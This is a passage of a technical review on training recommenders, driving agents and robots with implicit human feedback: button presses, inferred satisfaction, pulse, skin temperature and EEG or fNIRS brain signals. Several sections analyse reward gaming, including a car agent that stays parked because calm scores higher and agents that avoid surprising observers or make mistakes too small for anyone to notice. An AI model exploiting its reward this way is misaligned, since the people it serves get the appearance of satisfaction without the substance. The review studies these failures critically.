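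Dividing by α compensates for people who are dissatisfied but don't press the dislike button. Suppose only one in five dissatisfied users presses it and the rest skip. The method counts skips as satisfaction, so if a dislike counted as −1, an item that dissatisfied everybody would average 0.2 × (−1) + 0.8 × 1 = 0.6. Dividing −1 by α = 0.2 makes a dislike count as −5, which lowers the average to −0.2. In a simulation with these proportions, the policy still learnt what users liked.

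On each visit during training, the policy chooses an item and the user responds. The second model estimates how probable that item was given the response, the rule converts this estimate into a reward, and both models learn from the result. A good policy rarely shows items at random, so the second model gives extra weight to items the policy seldom chooses.

For the two types of user above, this method would get the ranking right, but the policy would learn nothing about type A's tastes unless A gave some clearer signal, such as watching to the end. A reaction from A can raise an item's probability by a factor of at most 0.5/0.4 = 1.25, so it would always earn a reward of zero. If type B values a tenth of all items, its reactions raise the probability of a valued item by a factor of 5.3 and would count. Type A breaks the third assumption because it reacts to many things it doesn't value.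 Maghakian and colleagues acknowledge that real users also give feedback by accident.

### Tests on news reactions and in production

The first test used 100 simulated users and 100 words of feedback. Half the words were good and half were bad, but half the users gave every word the opposite meaning. The method separated the users and the words into the correct groups.

A second simulation used Facebook posts from May to November 2016 by ABC News, CBS News, CNN, Fox News and *The New York Times*. The researchers treated each outlet's readers as one type of user and estimated from the posts' reaction counts whether those readers had a good, neutral or bad experience. They compared IGL-P, which used the angry emoji as its negative signal, with two simplified versions of Facebook's past rankings, one rewarded for emoji reactions and the other for comments.

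The emoji policy learnt to show CBS and CNN readers posts they disliked, because those readers expressed dissatisfaction through many of the emojis. The comment policy worked well for CBS readers but made readers of ABC, Fox and *The New York Times* more dissatisfied. Only IGL-P gave all five groups mostly posts they enjoyed, so a single reward can create differences between groups that a personalised reward reduces. But the simulated feedback depended only on the type of reader and their satisfaction, as IGL-P assumes, whereas real readers may press "angry" on a well-reported story because it is about something terrible. The method also learnt one style for each outlet's readers, so the test doesn't show how well it would handle differences between individuals.

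The production test used millions of logged interactions from an image recommender with hundreds of millions of users. The existing policy used a reward that engineers had designed by hand. IGL-P had 7% more clicks, 3% more likes and 7% more dislikes than this policy, but all three differences were within the margin of error. The results therefore don't support the claim in the paper's closing discussion that IGL-P outperformed the existing policy. Matching that policy without hand-tuning would still save engineers a lot of work.

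In a separate comparison, a policy trained only on clicks received 31% more dislikes than the reference policy, while IGL-P received 8% fewer. IGL-P also received slightly more clicks than the click-trained policy. A version of IGL-P without the dissatisfied state received 34% more dislikes than the hand-designed policy, because likes and dislikes are both rare and both depend strongly on the item. None of the production results compares groups of users, so only the simulation provides evidence that the method treats groups more equally.

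### Inferring satisfaction from what people do next

*MTRec* (2025) criticises denoising on the grounds that mistaken feedback isn't random. It uses inverse reinforcement learning, which infers the reward that would explain someone's behaviour. The paper assumes that users choose actions to maximise their total satisfaction over time, which it calls the mental reward.

Let Q(s, a) be the total reward a user can expect from taking action a in situation s and carrying on from there. The method assumes that the chance of an action is proportional to exp(Q). A user who clicks on 80% of videos in some situation must then value clicking 1.39 more than skipping, since exp(1.39) is about 4. The immediate reward is what remains after subtracting the value of the next situation, s′:

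r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ log(exp Q(s′, click) + exp Q(s′, skip))

where γ is the weight on the future. MTRec estimates a range of possible values for Q because a person's satisfaction varies for reasons the system can't see. It then adds a term to the recommender's ordinary loss:

−κ × [r(s, click) × ŷ + r(s, skip) × (1 − ŷ)]

Here κ sets the weight of the inferred reward. If skipping has a higher inferred reward than clicking, this term lowers the score ŷ even though the user clicked.

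On Amazon data, the method slightly improved the ranking accuracy of eight recommenders and greatly improved an offline estimate of how long people would keep clicking. Estimating a range of values instead of single values seems to add little. For a recommender called DIN on book data, the single-value version achieved about 95% of the improvement in that offline estimate. In a simulated shop, adding the inferred reward raised the click rates of two reinforcement learning policies from 54% to 68% and from 71% to 91%. The researchers inferred that reward from sessions they had chosen for their high click rates, so the rise in clicks is weak evidence of greater satisfaction.

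In a seven-day A/B test on a short-video platform with tens of millions of daily users, average viewing time rose by about 7%. The researchers take this as a sign of better recommendations, but they didn't ask viewers if the videos satisfied them. They concede that nobody has true labels for mental rewards, and offer indirect checks instead. One check is that the inferred reward falls over the first ten steps of a session, as expected if viewers are getting tired.

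*MTRec*'s central assumption is that users behave rationally, which Kleinberg and colleagues reject in their model of the impulsive self. If someone keeps watching because they find it hard to stop, *MTRec* will infer that watching makes them happy. IGL-P is partly protected because the meaning of a dislike button doesn't depend on the user behaving rationally, although people who can't stop watching may not press it.

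One way to check such inferences is to compare behaviour with what people say they want. *When Exposure Is Not Attention* (2026) does this for 698 users of a news recommender and finds a gap between the topics in their profiles and the articles they click. Among 175 users with at least ten clicks, a model could partly predict who would have a large gap (AUC 0.71), which suggests that the gap isn't all random noise. Some of it may come from outdated profiles, though, and the data can't rule this out because they don't record when people last changed their stated preferences.

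## Pulse and other bodily responses as a reward

Pulse, sweat and skin temperature change without the user deciding to send a signal, whereas clicking or pressing a dislike button is at least partly deliberate. Sensors can also record these responses many times a second. Both properties make them attractive as rewards for a task like driving, where the clearest sign of failure, a crash, is rare and comes too late to be useful.

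### Predicting a driver's pulse

A frightened person's body diverts blood from the skin towards the vital organs and muscles. An optical sensor on a finger records this as smaller pulse waves. McDuff and Kapoor (2018), in *Visceral Machines*, show a recording in which the waves started to shrink before a driver swerved round an obstacle and hit a wall. They wanted to give a driving agent the same early warning.

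They asked four experienced drivers to find their way out of a simulated maze of walls and ramps, for about 20 minutes each, with a pulse sensor on one finger. They scaled each person's pulse amplitude to run from 0 to 1, where a low value suggests stress, and trained a neural network to predict it from small greyscale images of the driver's view. An agent then learned to steer by reinforcement learning, with the reward

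r̂ = λr + (1 − λ)r̃

Here r is the reward for the task, r̃ is the predicted pulse amplitude, and λ, between 0 and 1, sets their relative weight. r was the car's speed in one task, its distance from the start in another, and 10 points for reaching a goal in a third. A collision gave −10 and ended the episode.

In all three tasks, agents with a mixed reward learned faster than agents with only the task reward (λ = 1) or only the predicted pulse (λ = 0). Each result is an average over ten training runs. McDuff and Kapoor show the gains as learning curves and do not give a summary number for the speed-up. They recommend intermediate values such as λ = 0.25.

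They measured safety by how long an episode lasted before a collision. Episodes generally lengthened sooner when the predicted pulse had more weight. Episodes were longer still when the pulse supplied the whole reward in the first episode and its share then shrank as 1/N, where N is the episode number. Its share is a tenth by the tenth episode, so the benefit came largely from the first few attempts. But episodes also last longer when a car hardly moves, so collisions per kilometre would have been a better measure.

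The evidence that the network learned much about the pulse varies by driver. McDuff and Kapoor trained it on the first three-quarters of each recording and tested it on the rest, where its root-mean-square error ranged from 0.10 to 0.19. Random predictions did much worse, but they are a weak baseline. For the first driver, whose network they used in the driving experiments, the error was 0.189, compared with 0.339 for random predictions. If the random predictions were spread evenly between 0 and 1, always predicting 0.5 would have given an error of about 0.18, slightly better than the network. For the second driver, the network clearly did better than this constant prediction, with an error of 0.10 compared with 0.23 by the same calculation. The first driver's network may still have ranked scenes sensibly while getting the overall level wrong.

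Even a poor predictor could have helped, because when every step earns a positive reward, the car collects more reward by avoiding the collision that ends the episode. McDuff and Kapoor didn't try a constant reward, which would have isolated this effect. They did replace the predicted pulse with a reward that increased with distance from the nearest wall, which is also positive at every step. The predicted pulse did better in the speed task, so it probably did more than reward longer episodes.

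The reported results were similar with the other three drivers' networks, so the method doesn't depend on one driver. It wasn't tested on new drivers, though, because the test frames always came from drivers whose earlier frames were in the training data. The maze was also far simpler than a road with other traffic.

### Rewarding a prediction instead of a body

The network served as a reward model, so no driver wore a sensor while the agent was learning. This let the agent crash thousands of times without frightening anyone, but when the network wrongly scored a scene as calm, the agent got the same reward as for a scene that really would have calmed a driver.

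The network was trained on what people saw while trying to get out of the maze. An agent that starts by steering at random will reach views those people never saw, such as a blank wall filling the image, and the network's output for them is unreliable. Its final layer is linear, so nothing keeps the output below 1 for an unfamiliar image. If one such view scored 3, the agent would be strongly rewarded for returning to it. This would be extremal Goodhart, as with the reward models that score answer length. McDuff and Kapoor don't report this happening, and the collision penalty and the task reward would outweigh the extra reward in some cases.

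The agent can also exploit a correct prediction, because people are calm in a car that barely moves. Suppose a parked car has a task reward of 0 and a predicted amplitude of 0.9, while a moving car has 2 and 0.5. At λ = 0.25, the moving car earns 0.875 and the parked one 0.675. At λ = 0.1, the moving car earns 0.65 and the parked one 0.81, so staying parked earns more. The two rewards are equal at λ = 1/6, but measuring speed in kilometres per hour instead of metres per second would lower that threshold to about 0.05. The right λ therefore depends on the units of the task reward as well as on how much safety matters. In McDuff and Kapoor's own runs, agents with a low λ made only "minimal movements".

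A direct test would put people in the trained agent's car and measure their pulse. McDuff and Kapoor cite a drawing experiment that came closer to such a test. A model trained on one group's smiles produced sketches that evoked more positive facial expressions in other people.

### A brain response predicted from camera images

In *Neuro-Cognitive Reward Modeling for Human-Centered Autonomous Vehicle Control*, Zhuang, Chang and colleagues (2026) used the same design with a brain response in place of the pulse. They recruited 32 people to drive in a virtual-reality simulator while wearing a 64-electrode cap, but kept the data from only 20 because the other 12 had motion sickness or weren't engaged enough in the task. In the main scenario, participants followed a car that braked without warning. The brain's electrical activity typically shows a positive peak, called the P3, about 300 to 500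 milliseconds after a surprising event. The P3 was larger when participants had to brake themselves than when the simulator braked for them, and a later peak was associated with slower braking.

The researchers divided the trials into strong and weak responses, with about half in each group. They trained a small network to tell the two apart from images of the scene in which each pixel was labelled by object type, such as road or vehicle. The network classified 82% of the trials kept out of training correctly, compared with about 50% for guessing. Zhuang and colleagues describe this as a check of robustness across participants, but they don't state that they kept each person's trials entirely in either the training set or the test set, so accuracy may be lower for a new driver.

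The agent's reward at each step was

r = −(predicted chance of a strong response) − 100 for a collision − ω for standing almost still + δ × (reward for a good following gap)

where ω and δ are weights. The penalty for standing still and the reward for keeping up with the car in front address the preference for calm over progress that McDuff and Kapoor encountered. As in their experiment, the agent needed no live human signal, unlike the systems that decode the brain activity of a person watching a robot at work.

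Zhuang and colleagues trained five agents with each method and tested them in simulated towns they hadn't trained in. The driving score is the percentage of the route completed, multiplied by 0.6 for each collision.

| Training method | Score, emergency braking | Score, left turn across traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | 16 ± 19 | 45 ± 19 |
| Imitation of human drivers | 55 ± 29 | 29 ± 3 |
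| Reward model trained on people's stated preferences | 66 ± 39 | 49 ± 28 |
| Predicted brain response in the reward | 79 ± 31 | 57 ± 10 |

In the braking scenario, the brain-response reward clearly beat standard reinforcement learning, but its 13-point lead over stated preferences is much less certain. If the ± figures are standard deviations across the five agents, that lead has a standard error of about 22 points. The brain signal's main advantage may be convenience, because the preference model needed three people to compare 2,000 pairs of clips, which took about ten hours. The brain data, though, needed 32 volunteers and a laboratory.

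It is also unclear how much of the gain came from the brain responses. A strong response usually meant that the car in front had braked suddenly, so the network may have learned to detect dangerous braking. A network trained to recognise the same scenes from distances and speeds, which the simulator records exactly, might have helped the agent as much. McDuff and Kapoor tested a simple version of this alternative by comparing with distance to the wall, but Zhuang and colleagues have no equivalent test. They acknowledge that their predictor works only for the scenario it was trained on.

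### Why the same reading can mean different things

Both driving experiments treat a bodily response as if it had one meaning. Suppose a fit person has a resting pulse of 50 beats a minute, another has one of 75, and an unpleasant phone call raises each by 20. A detector that reports stress above 90 would report it for the second person but not the first. Subtracting each person's resting pulse would correct this, but the detector would still report stress when either of them climbed the stairs.

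The sensor adds its own errors. *HARENA* and other work on body-worn sensors must allow for differences in where people wear a device and how they move. Participants in *Real-Time Stress Experiences and Physiological and Psychological Responses Among LGBTQ+ Young Adults* were told to wear their watches fairly tight to improve heartbeat detection. A chest sensor measures variation in the time between heartbeats more accurately, but few people would wear one all day.

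Even if the pulse were measured perfectly, its cause would remain uncertain. Björn Siepe, Eiko Fried and colleagues gave Garmin watches to 781 students for three months and asked them how they felt four times a day. According to Leiden University's *Does your smartwatch say you’re stressed?* (2025), people rarely reported feeling stressed when the watch indicated that they were. Fried explains that a raised heart rate may come from fear, excitement, stress or sexual arousal. According to Android Authority, he said his own watch had registered stress at the gym and while he was catching up with an old friend at a wedding.

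The study's abstract, in the University of Marburg's *New publication* (2025), reports a robust association between the watches' sleep measures and people's own reports, a weaker one for tiredness, and none for stress in most individuals. It also suggests that the two measures of stress may partly be measuring different things. A watch could correctly detect bodily arousal in someone who correctly reports not being stressed. This mismatch becomes a systematic error when a system uses the reading as a reward. A program rewarded for lowering the reading would learn to discourage exercise and parties, because they can arouse the body without causing stress.

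### Stress detectors on unfamiliar wearers

Differences between people would matter less if a detector trained on enough people worked for everyone. Researchers usually check this with a held-out-user test, which leaves each participant out of training in turn and tests the detector on that person.

*The Personalization Gap in Wearable Stress Detection* (Oliver and Dakshit, 2025) compared this test with an easier one in which every participant appeared in both the training and test data. The recordings came from 15 people who wore a chest sensor in a laboratory. The same kind of network had to classify the person as stressed, amused or neutral from one second of one signal.

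| Signal | Accuracy, new person | Accuracy, person seen in training |
|---|---|---|
| Heart's electrical activity | 83.0% | 99.94% |
| Movement (average of three directions) | 78.0% | 99.81% |
| Skin conductance | 75.3% | 99.95% |
| Breathing | 69.0% | 99.95% |
| Muscle activity | 60.7% | 99.91% |
| Temperature | 55.0% | 99.93% |

Averaged over all eight channels, accuracy was 72.1% for a new person and 99.9% for someone seen in training. Only part of this 28-point gap comes from differences between people, because each participant was recorded in a single session, and a network trained on that person could also learn features of the session. Recall for the temperature channel was 34% for new people, about what guessing among three states would give, but almost perfect for familiar ones. Body temperature drifts slowly, so the network may have learned when in the session a reading was taken.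 A fairer test of personal models would train on one day and test on another.

Movement was better than skin conductance at detecting stress in new people, although it isn't a direct measure of stress. Oliver and Dakshit suggest that it captures activity and context. In a laboratory, the stressful task may involve different movements from the amusing one. A detector that relied on that difference could fail outside the laboratory, even for the people it was trained on.

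Other recent tests also found large drops in accuracy on new people or wide differences between people. *Volatile Organic Compounds for Stress Detection* (2025) combined heart rate and skin conductance with sensors for airborne compounds. Average accuracy across 24 people fell by 12 points to 65.3% when each person was new to the model, and individual results ranged from 38.9% to 93.5%. *Why Nonlinear Models Matter* (2025) reports average accuracies on new people of 71% for a dataset on stress and exercise, 63% for one on exam performance, and 50% for one on mental load. It also found new people harder to classify than new sessions with familiar people, which suggests that single-session recordings aren't the only reason for the drop in accuracy on new people.

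Results also depend on the dataset. The best method in *DeepFeature* (2025) had an AUC of 0.80 on new people in the dataset that Oliver and Dakshit used, but 0.55, barely above chance, in another. Many researchers also cut a recording into overlapping stretches and divide these at random between the training and test sets, which can put the same heartbeats in both and inflate the results. *HARENA* (2026) cites evidence that avoiding such overlap lowers accuracy by ten points on average in the related task of recognising physical activities.

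These results don't rule out bodily rewards. Someone who wears a watch every day could supply the data for a personal model. *Detecting momentary reward and affect with real-time passive digital sensor data* notes that earlier studies linking such signals to momentary stress and mood used some of each participant's own data in training. But a system that relies on a general model from the first day will misread many users.

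### A music player fitted to its listeners

In *Tune in to your emotions*, Janssen, van den Broek and Westerink (2011) built a music player that learned how each song affected one listener's skin temperature. They chose skin temperature because it changes slowly, like a mood, and is less sensitive to sensor movement than pulse or skin conductance.

They first played happy or sad music to 24 people in a laboratory. The people who heard happy music had cooler fingers, so the player would try to improve mood by choosing music that cooled the skin. In McDuff and Kapoor's simulator, blood leaving the fingers was a sign of fear, and less blood also tends to make fingers cooler. Cooler fingers could therefore indicate either a better mood or fear, so a reward based on finger temperature would have to account for what the person was doing, such as listening to music or driving.

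Three men then used the player at their desks in a shared office. Each heard 27 of his own songs once on each of nine days, spread over about a month. Coffee, jokes from colleagues and unwelcome emails also affected the readings, but the researchers varied the order of the songs so that no song would regularly coincide with the same disturbance. Over nine hearings, much of this noise would average out.

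The player first expressed each temperature as a number of standard deviations above or below that session's average. It then corrected for the starting level, because warm skin tends to cool and cool skin tends to warm whatever is playing. With z for the temperature before the song,

effect of the song = measured change − (w₁z + w₀)

and w₁ and w₀ fitted separately for each listener. The values of w₁ were −0.30, −0.68 and −0.24. Suppose w₀ is zero and a listener who starts one standard deviation above average cools by 0.5 during a song. For the second listener, the player would expect a fall of 0.68, so it would conclude that the song had warmed him by 0.18. For the third it would expect a fall of 0.24 and conclude that the song had cooled him by 0.26. One formula for everybody would get the direction wrong for one of them.

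The player used the nine corrected changes to estimate the probability that a song would cool the listener by at least half a standard deviation, and the probability that it would warm him by at least that much. These probabilities distinguish a song with no effect from one that cools him on some days and warms him on others, although the average change might be zero for both. The player then chose the five songs most likely to cool him and the five most likely to warm him.

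In a two-week trial with the same three men, the cooling playlist lowered skin temperature from 0.68 standard deviations above average to 0.58 below. The warming playlist caused no significant change, but by the fourth song skin temperature differed significantly between the two playlists. Before the experiment, the men had rated how they expected each song to make them feel, from −2 to 2. The songs chosen for cooling averaged 0.8 and those chosen for warming −0.4. Unlike the driving experiments, this trial measured how people's bodies responded to the system's choices. It is good evidence that a personal model can work amid the noise of an office, though only for three people, and Janssen and colleagues didn't compare the personal model with a general one. They also didn't ask the men about their mood during the trial, so the evidence that mood improved is indirect.

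A personal model can also be wrong on a particular day. In one session, one man's skin was warmer during the cooling playlist than during the warming one. He had described himself as very frustrated, sad and tense, and Janssen and colleagues suspect that cheerful music annoyed him. They suggest that the player could start with neutral songs on such days, or let the listener choose.

New users also have to hear each song several times before the player can predict its effect. Janssen and colleagues propose starting with other people's responses and replacing them with the listener's own data as they arrive. Songs can lose their effect through repetition. The University of Groningen's *Affective music player is perfect DJ* describes a related player that updates its prediction after each hearing, so it can detect when a listener has tired of a cheerful song.

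## Brain signals as a reward for robots and game agents

Electroencephalography (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. The brain's response to an event starts within a fraction of a second, so researchers can match it to a single move by a robot or a game character. They can rarely match a raised pulse to the event that caused it. Most attempts to use EEG as a reward rely on the error-related potential, a response that appears when people make a mistake or see one. The observer doesn't have to press a button, which helps people who can't and suits tasks that move too fast for button presses.

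### Detecting an error in EEG

*Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback* (Poole and Lee, 2021) describes the response as a dip in voltage 80 to 300 milliseconds after the mistake, followed by a peak at 200 to 500 milliseconds. The paper's example shows both clearly, but it averages 185 recordings from one person. In a single recording, other brain activity and electrical noise can hide the response. A learning agent needs feedback on each move, so it depends on a decoder, a model that classifies one recording at a time.

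In *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning using EEG-based Implicit Human Feedback*, Xu, Agarwal and colleagues (2020) built an error decoder by showing people moves already known to be right or wrong. They took 800 milliseconds of EEG for each move and averaged the recordings of each kind into two templates. They used the templates to find the combination of electrodes that made the response stand out most. A regression then gave each recording a score, and any score above a cutoff counted as a detected error. In the simplest version of the reward, the agent loses a fixed amount whenever the decoder detects an error.

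### The arithmetic of a faulty decoder

Suppose the penalty is 1. Let a be the false-alarm rate, the share of good actions that the decoder marks as errors, and b the miss rate, the share of bad actions that it lets through. Then

expected reward for a good action = −a

expected reward for a bad action = −(1 − b)

difference = 1 − a − b

With a perfect decoder, the average rewards for the good and bad actions differ by 1. With a = 0.2 and b = 0.3, the good action averages −0.2 and the bad one −0.7, so the difference is halved. The agent needs more experience to learn which action is better, but the good action still has the higher average reward as long as a + b < 1.

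This holds even when most penalties are mistaken. If an agent makes 90 good moves and 10 bad ones, this decoder will penalise 18 of the good moves and 7 of the bad ones. A good move still has a 20% chance of a penalty, compared with 70% for a bad one.

The table applies the formula to Xu and colleagues' accuracy figures for a maze game. These figures cover 12 people, although the paper describes recruiting only five. The last column estimates how many times the agent would have to try each of two moves before the difference between their average rewards was twice its standard error.

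| | Good moves recognised | Bad moves recognised | 1 − a − b | Tries of each move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example above | 80% | 70% | 0.50 | 6 |
| Average person | 70% | 73% | 0.43 | 9 |
| Person with the clearest signal | 85% | 80% | 0.65 | 3 |
| Person with the weakest signal | 56% | 60% | 0.16 | 76 |

If one robot learned from several observers at once, the person with the clearest signal would have about four times as much influence as the person with the weakest, regardless of what either wanted. Dividing each person's feedback by their own 1 − a − b would correct this, as it does for people who click at different rates, but it would also magnify the noise from the weakest signal.

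### Correct moves that surprise the observer

The formula assumes that every good action has the same false-alarm rate. That may not be true, because a decoder could mistake surprise for disapproval. The P3, the response to surprise that the driving study used, overlaps in time with the error-related potential.

Suppose a robot arm finds a shorter route behind a box, and the observer, who hadn't thought of it, reacts so strongly that the decoder reports an error 75% of the time. The correct move then earns an average reward of −0.75, while an ordinary wrong move averages −0.7, so the agent learns to prefer the wrong move. If the decoder reported an error for the new route only 50% of the time, the agent would prefer that route to a wrong move, but would choose a familiar correct route over both, even a longer one. An agent trained this way would learn to avoid surprising people. Observers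 might stop reacting after seeing the new route a few times, but an agent that avoids the route gives them few chances to see it.

This problem is only mild in Xu and colleagues' maze data. The decoder recognised an average of 75% of correct moves across the different situations in the maze, with a standard deviation of 7 points, so false alarms were spread fairly evenly. But a small maze has few correct moves that could surprise anyone. Recognition of wrong moves varied more, with a standard deviation of 13 points. The decoder recognised 77% of moves into a wrong square and 72% of errors in which the character stayed where it was, so the agent would be penalised slightly less often for the second kind of mistake.

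### Learning a maze from an observer's reactions

Earlier studies had used error-related potentials as the only reward in very simple tasks. Xu and colleagues wanted to add them to the ordinary reward in somewhat harder tasks. Five people watched a computer play three games: moving a cursor to a target, catching a falling egg, and getting through a maze on a 10-by-10 grid. The computer moved every 1.5 seconds, and each session lasted less than 15 minutes.

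Training a decoder requires knowing which moves are wrong. If researchers knew this for the maze, they could tell the agent directly and wouldn't need an observer. Xu and colleagues therefore trained the decoder on the egg game, where the best move is obvious, and used it unchanged on the maze. Its average AUC was 0.81, compared with 0.89 for a decoder trained on the maze itself and 0.69 for one trained on the cursor game. The transfer was between games for the same observer, so it isn't evidence that a decoder will work for a new person. Xu and colleagues argue that the response is universal because it appears across tasks, people and even monkeys, but its strength and shape can still differ between people.

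Their main method collects all the feedback before the agent starts learning. A search program generates 10 or 20 complete attempts at the maze, an observer watches them, and the decoder labels every move. The researchers then fit a model of the moves the observer would choose and derive a reward from it. The model treats the observer's choices as probabilities, so one false label doesn't become a firm rule. In a comparison using two people's data, this worked better than fitting a neural network directly to the labels.

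The brain-based reward also fades. Its weight in episode e is

β(e) = 3 × exp(−e/80)

which falls from 3 at the start to 1.1 after 80 episodes and 0.15 after 240. By then the agent is learning almost entirely from whether it solves the maze. A fading reward should limit lasting harm from false labels, including any caused by surprise, though it suits only tasks that have a reliable reward of their own. McDuff and Kapoor's driving agent gained from a similar schedule for the predicted pulse.

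With brain feedback, the agent learned 2.25 times faster than with the game's reward alone. The method needed about 506 labels per person, which take about 13 minutes of watching at one move every 1.5 seconds. A version that used feedback on every training step needed 2,070 labels and learned more slowly.

Xu and colleagues also tested whether people could press a key instead. They asked online workers to mark each of a maze agent's moves as right or wrong. Those who responded to at least half of the moves correctly marked 74% of right moves and 53% of wrong ones at a pace of 1.5 seconds per move. At half a second per move, these figures fell to 56% and 22%. EEG did better on wrong moves, but the EEG data came from laboratory volunteers, while the key presses came from anonymous workers who may not have been paying attention. A fairer test would have the same people press keys in some sessions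 and wear the cap in others. Many workers also said they would need between 1.5 and 3 seconds per move, so a slower game might remove much of EEG's advantage.

### A graded reward for a robot arm

A yes-or-no decoder treats a borderline recording like an obvious one. Kim, Shin and Lee (2025), in *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, use the decoder's estimated probability of an error, p, instead:

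reward from the brain signal = 1 − p

A clear error with p = 0.9 gets a reward of 0.1, and an uncertain case with p = 0.55 gets 0.45. A graded reward keeps information that a cutoff throws away, but it doesn't remove the decoder's errors. If p averages 0.35 for good actions and 0.65 for bad ones, their expected rewards differ by 0.3. A surprising good action could still score worse than a familiar bad one.

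The agent controlled a simulated robot arm that had to pick up a can and put it down elsewhere without hitting four other objects. The EEG came from an existing dataset of 12 people who had watched a real robot behave unexpectedly. Kim and colleagues tested the decoder on each person after training it on the other 11. Accuracy was usually between 70% and 90%, though for some people it was barely above chance. These figures are hard to judge without knowing what share of the recordings contained errors. If that share was 30%, a decoder that never reported an error would be right 70% of the time.

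The researchers compared three rewards. The sparse reward credited only task completion and penalised collisions, the dense reward also credited staying close to an expert's path, and the third added the brain signal. The table gives results from the last third of training.

| Reward | Success rate | Path efficiency | Deviation from expert path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse | 0% | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| Dense | 54% | 0.74 | 0.43 |
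| With brain signal | 39% | 0.59 | 0.45 |

Going from no successes to 39% is a large improvement. Kim and colleagues call the result comparable to the dense reward. That is generous for a success rate about 15 points lower, although results varied so much between runs that the gap is uncertain. They attribute the lower path efficiency to the arm following people's preferences, such as keeping clear of obstacles, instead of taking the shortest path.

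The experiment can't support that explanation, because the 12 people never saw the simulated arm and their recordings contain no reaction to its movements. For replayed EEG to guide the arm, the simulation needs a rule for when to play a recording with an error and when to play one without. That rule, which the paper doesn't describe, determined which movements counted as good or bad, while the EEG added realistic noise. The experiment is therefore useful evidence that an agent can learn despite a noisy decoder, but it doesn't show that the agent learned what people want.

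Kim and colleagues also varied the weight of the brain signal and got the best results with 0.7, the highest of three settings. The weight also mattered in *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals* (2025), where a seven-jointed arm had to reach a target among obstacles. With some weights, the arm's success rate at times exceeded its rate with the sparse reward, and with the best weight the arm learned faster across all participants. A new user would need a weight chosen in advance, so the fairest test would be to choose the weight using some people's data and report results for others.

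### Blood oxygen as a slower signal

Functional near-infrared spectroscopy (fNIRS) uses a headband that shines infrared light into the front of the brain and measures changes in blood flow and oxygen. It tolerates movement better than EEG and locates activity more precisely, but the blood takes about five to seven seconds to respond. An agent that moved every 1.5 seconds, as in Xu and colleagues' games, would make about four moves in that time, so the signal is better suited to judging a stretch of behaviour than a single move.

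Santaniello, Russell and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reinforcement Learning from Neural Feedback*, recruited 25 people aged 19 to 27, who watched or controlled a robot arm moving a block, a spacecraft landing on the moon, and a bird flying between pipes. In the watching sessions, the agent played well at first and then began to fail at a random point, for example by moving the robot arm smoothly to the wrong place. The researchers trained a model to tell good stretches from bad ones using windows of five to seven seconds.

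Their main measure was F1, which combines precision and recall. Guessing would score 0.50.

| Tested on | Watching the robot | Watching the spacecraft | Watching the bird | Average, including playing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People seen in training | 0.72 | 0.61 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| New people | 0.54 | 0.45 | 0.44 | 0.49 |
| New people, after tuning | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.55 |

The model did no better than guessing on new people. Tuning it on about 20% of the new person's data raised the average by six points, or 13% in relative terms (the paper gives nearly 17%). Each condition lasted two to five minutes, so this calibration needed at most a minute of data per task.

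The tuned model would still make a poor reward. If it made both kinds of error equally often, an F1 of 0.55 would mean a = b = 0.45 and a difference of only 0.1 between good and bad behaviour. By the same rule, the agent would need about 200 examples each of good and bad behaviour, compared with nine for the average person in Xu and colleagues' maze.

Even the small gain may be overstated. The windows began only one or two seconds apart, so if the researchers divided them at random, the tuning and test data overlapped, as in some studies of stress detectors. The scores for familiar people may be inflated for the same reason. Models that predicted how far the agent's actions were from good ones explained about 80% of the variation for people seen in training, but only 1% for new people controlling the spacecraft. Tuning on 30% of each new person's data raised this to 23%. Santaniello and colleagues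 considered none of the other conditions good enough to use.

*Mapping Neural Signals to Agent Performance* (Santaniello, Sassaroli and colleagues, 2025), an earlier report on the project, gave higher scores for people whose data was used in training. In one comparison, F1 rose from 72% to 86% when the researchers reduced the inputs to a few statistics. Most models transferred poorly to other people and tasks, so the higher scores didn't make the signal more usable for new users.

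EEG decoders seem to transfer to new people better than fNIRS decoders do, but the tests differed in more than the sensor. The EEG recordings began at a known moment, when the robot did something unexpected. The fNIRS windows covered long stretches of play in which a participant might not have noticed anything wrong.

### Recorded feedback and exploitation

None of these experiments clearly shows an agent learning from a person who was watching it at the time. Santaniello and colleagues trained no agent, and Kim and colleagues replayed old recordings. In Xu and colleagues' main method, people reacted to the maze that the agent had to learn, but before it began training. Their version with feedback on every step sounds live but probably reused recordings too, because 2,070 labels would have taken about 52 minutes to collect and the sessions lasted less than 15.

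The difference matters because live observers get tired, get used to the agent's mistakes and stop paying attention. Santaniello and colleagues' participants called some of the watching tasks "boring". Under Kim and colleagues' formula, the agent gets nearly the full reward when the observer's brain shows no error response, so inattention counts as approval. An agent could raise its reward by being dull, by making mistakes too small or slow for anyone to notice, or by hardly moving, like the cautious cars in McDuff and Kapoor's simulator. This would be feedback gaming even if the decoder read every brain response correctly.

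None of the three teams reports a search for such behaviour. Xu and colleagues tested whether their method could withstand false labels, but no agent had learned to produce those labels. One way to look for exploitation would be to let the decoder's reward rise over a long training run while people who gave no feedback during training judged the agent's actions. It would also help to insert obvious mistakes occasionally and check that the observer still reacted.

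### Adding brain data to human ratings

In January 2026, Maël Donoso of the company Ouroboros Neurotechnologies proposed using brain data to train large general-purpose models such as those behind chatbots. Donoso (2026) argues in *A New Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* that ratings capture only a small part of a person's judgement. For example, two annotators may prefer the same answer, one confidently and the other after a long struggle. Brain activity might reveal that difference, as well as surprise, effort or a sense of reward that an annotator can't easily express.

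He calls one of his methods reinforcement learning from human brain. It adds a term to the usual objective for training on human preferences:

average (r + αB) − β × KL(new policy, original policy)

r is the score from a reward model trained on ratings, B is a number derived from activity in brain regions that respond to value, and α sets the weight of B. The last term is the usual penalty for moving away from the original model. Donoso also suggests other uses for the signal, such as giving more weight to confident ratings.

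Companies already pay people to rate answers, so adding an EEG headset to those sessions should cost little more. Donoso also points out that training can average over many people, so it can tolerate more noise than a device that has to respond correctly to one user. Averaging reduces random noise but not systematic error, which would arise if the chosen brain regions also respond to charm or familiar opinions.

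EEG, the cheaper option, may not record the signals that the proposal needs. It picks up activity mainly from the brain's outer layer and locates it poorly, while the ventral striatum, one of the regions Donoso names, lies deep inside the brain. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) can measure activity there, but the annotator has to lie still in an expensive scanner. As Donoso acknowledges, activity in a region also doesn't identify a single mental process.

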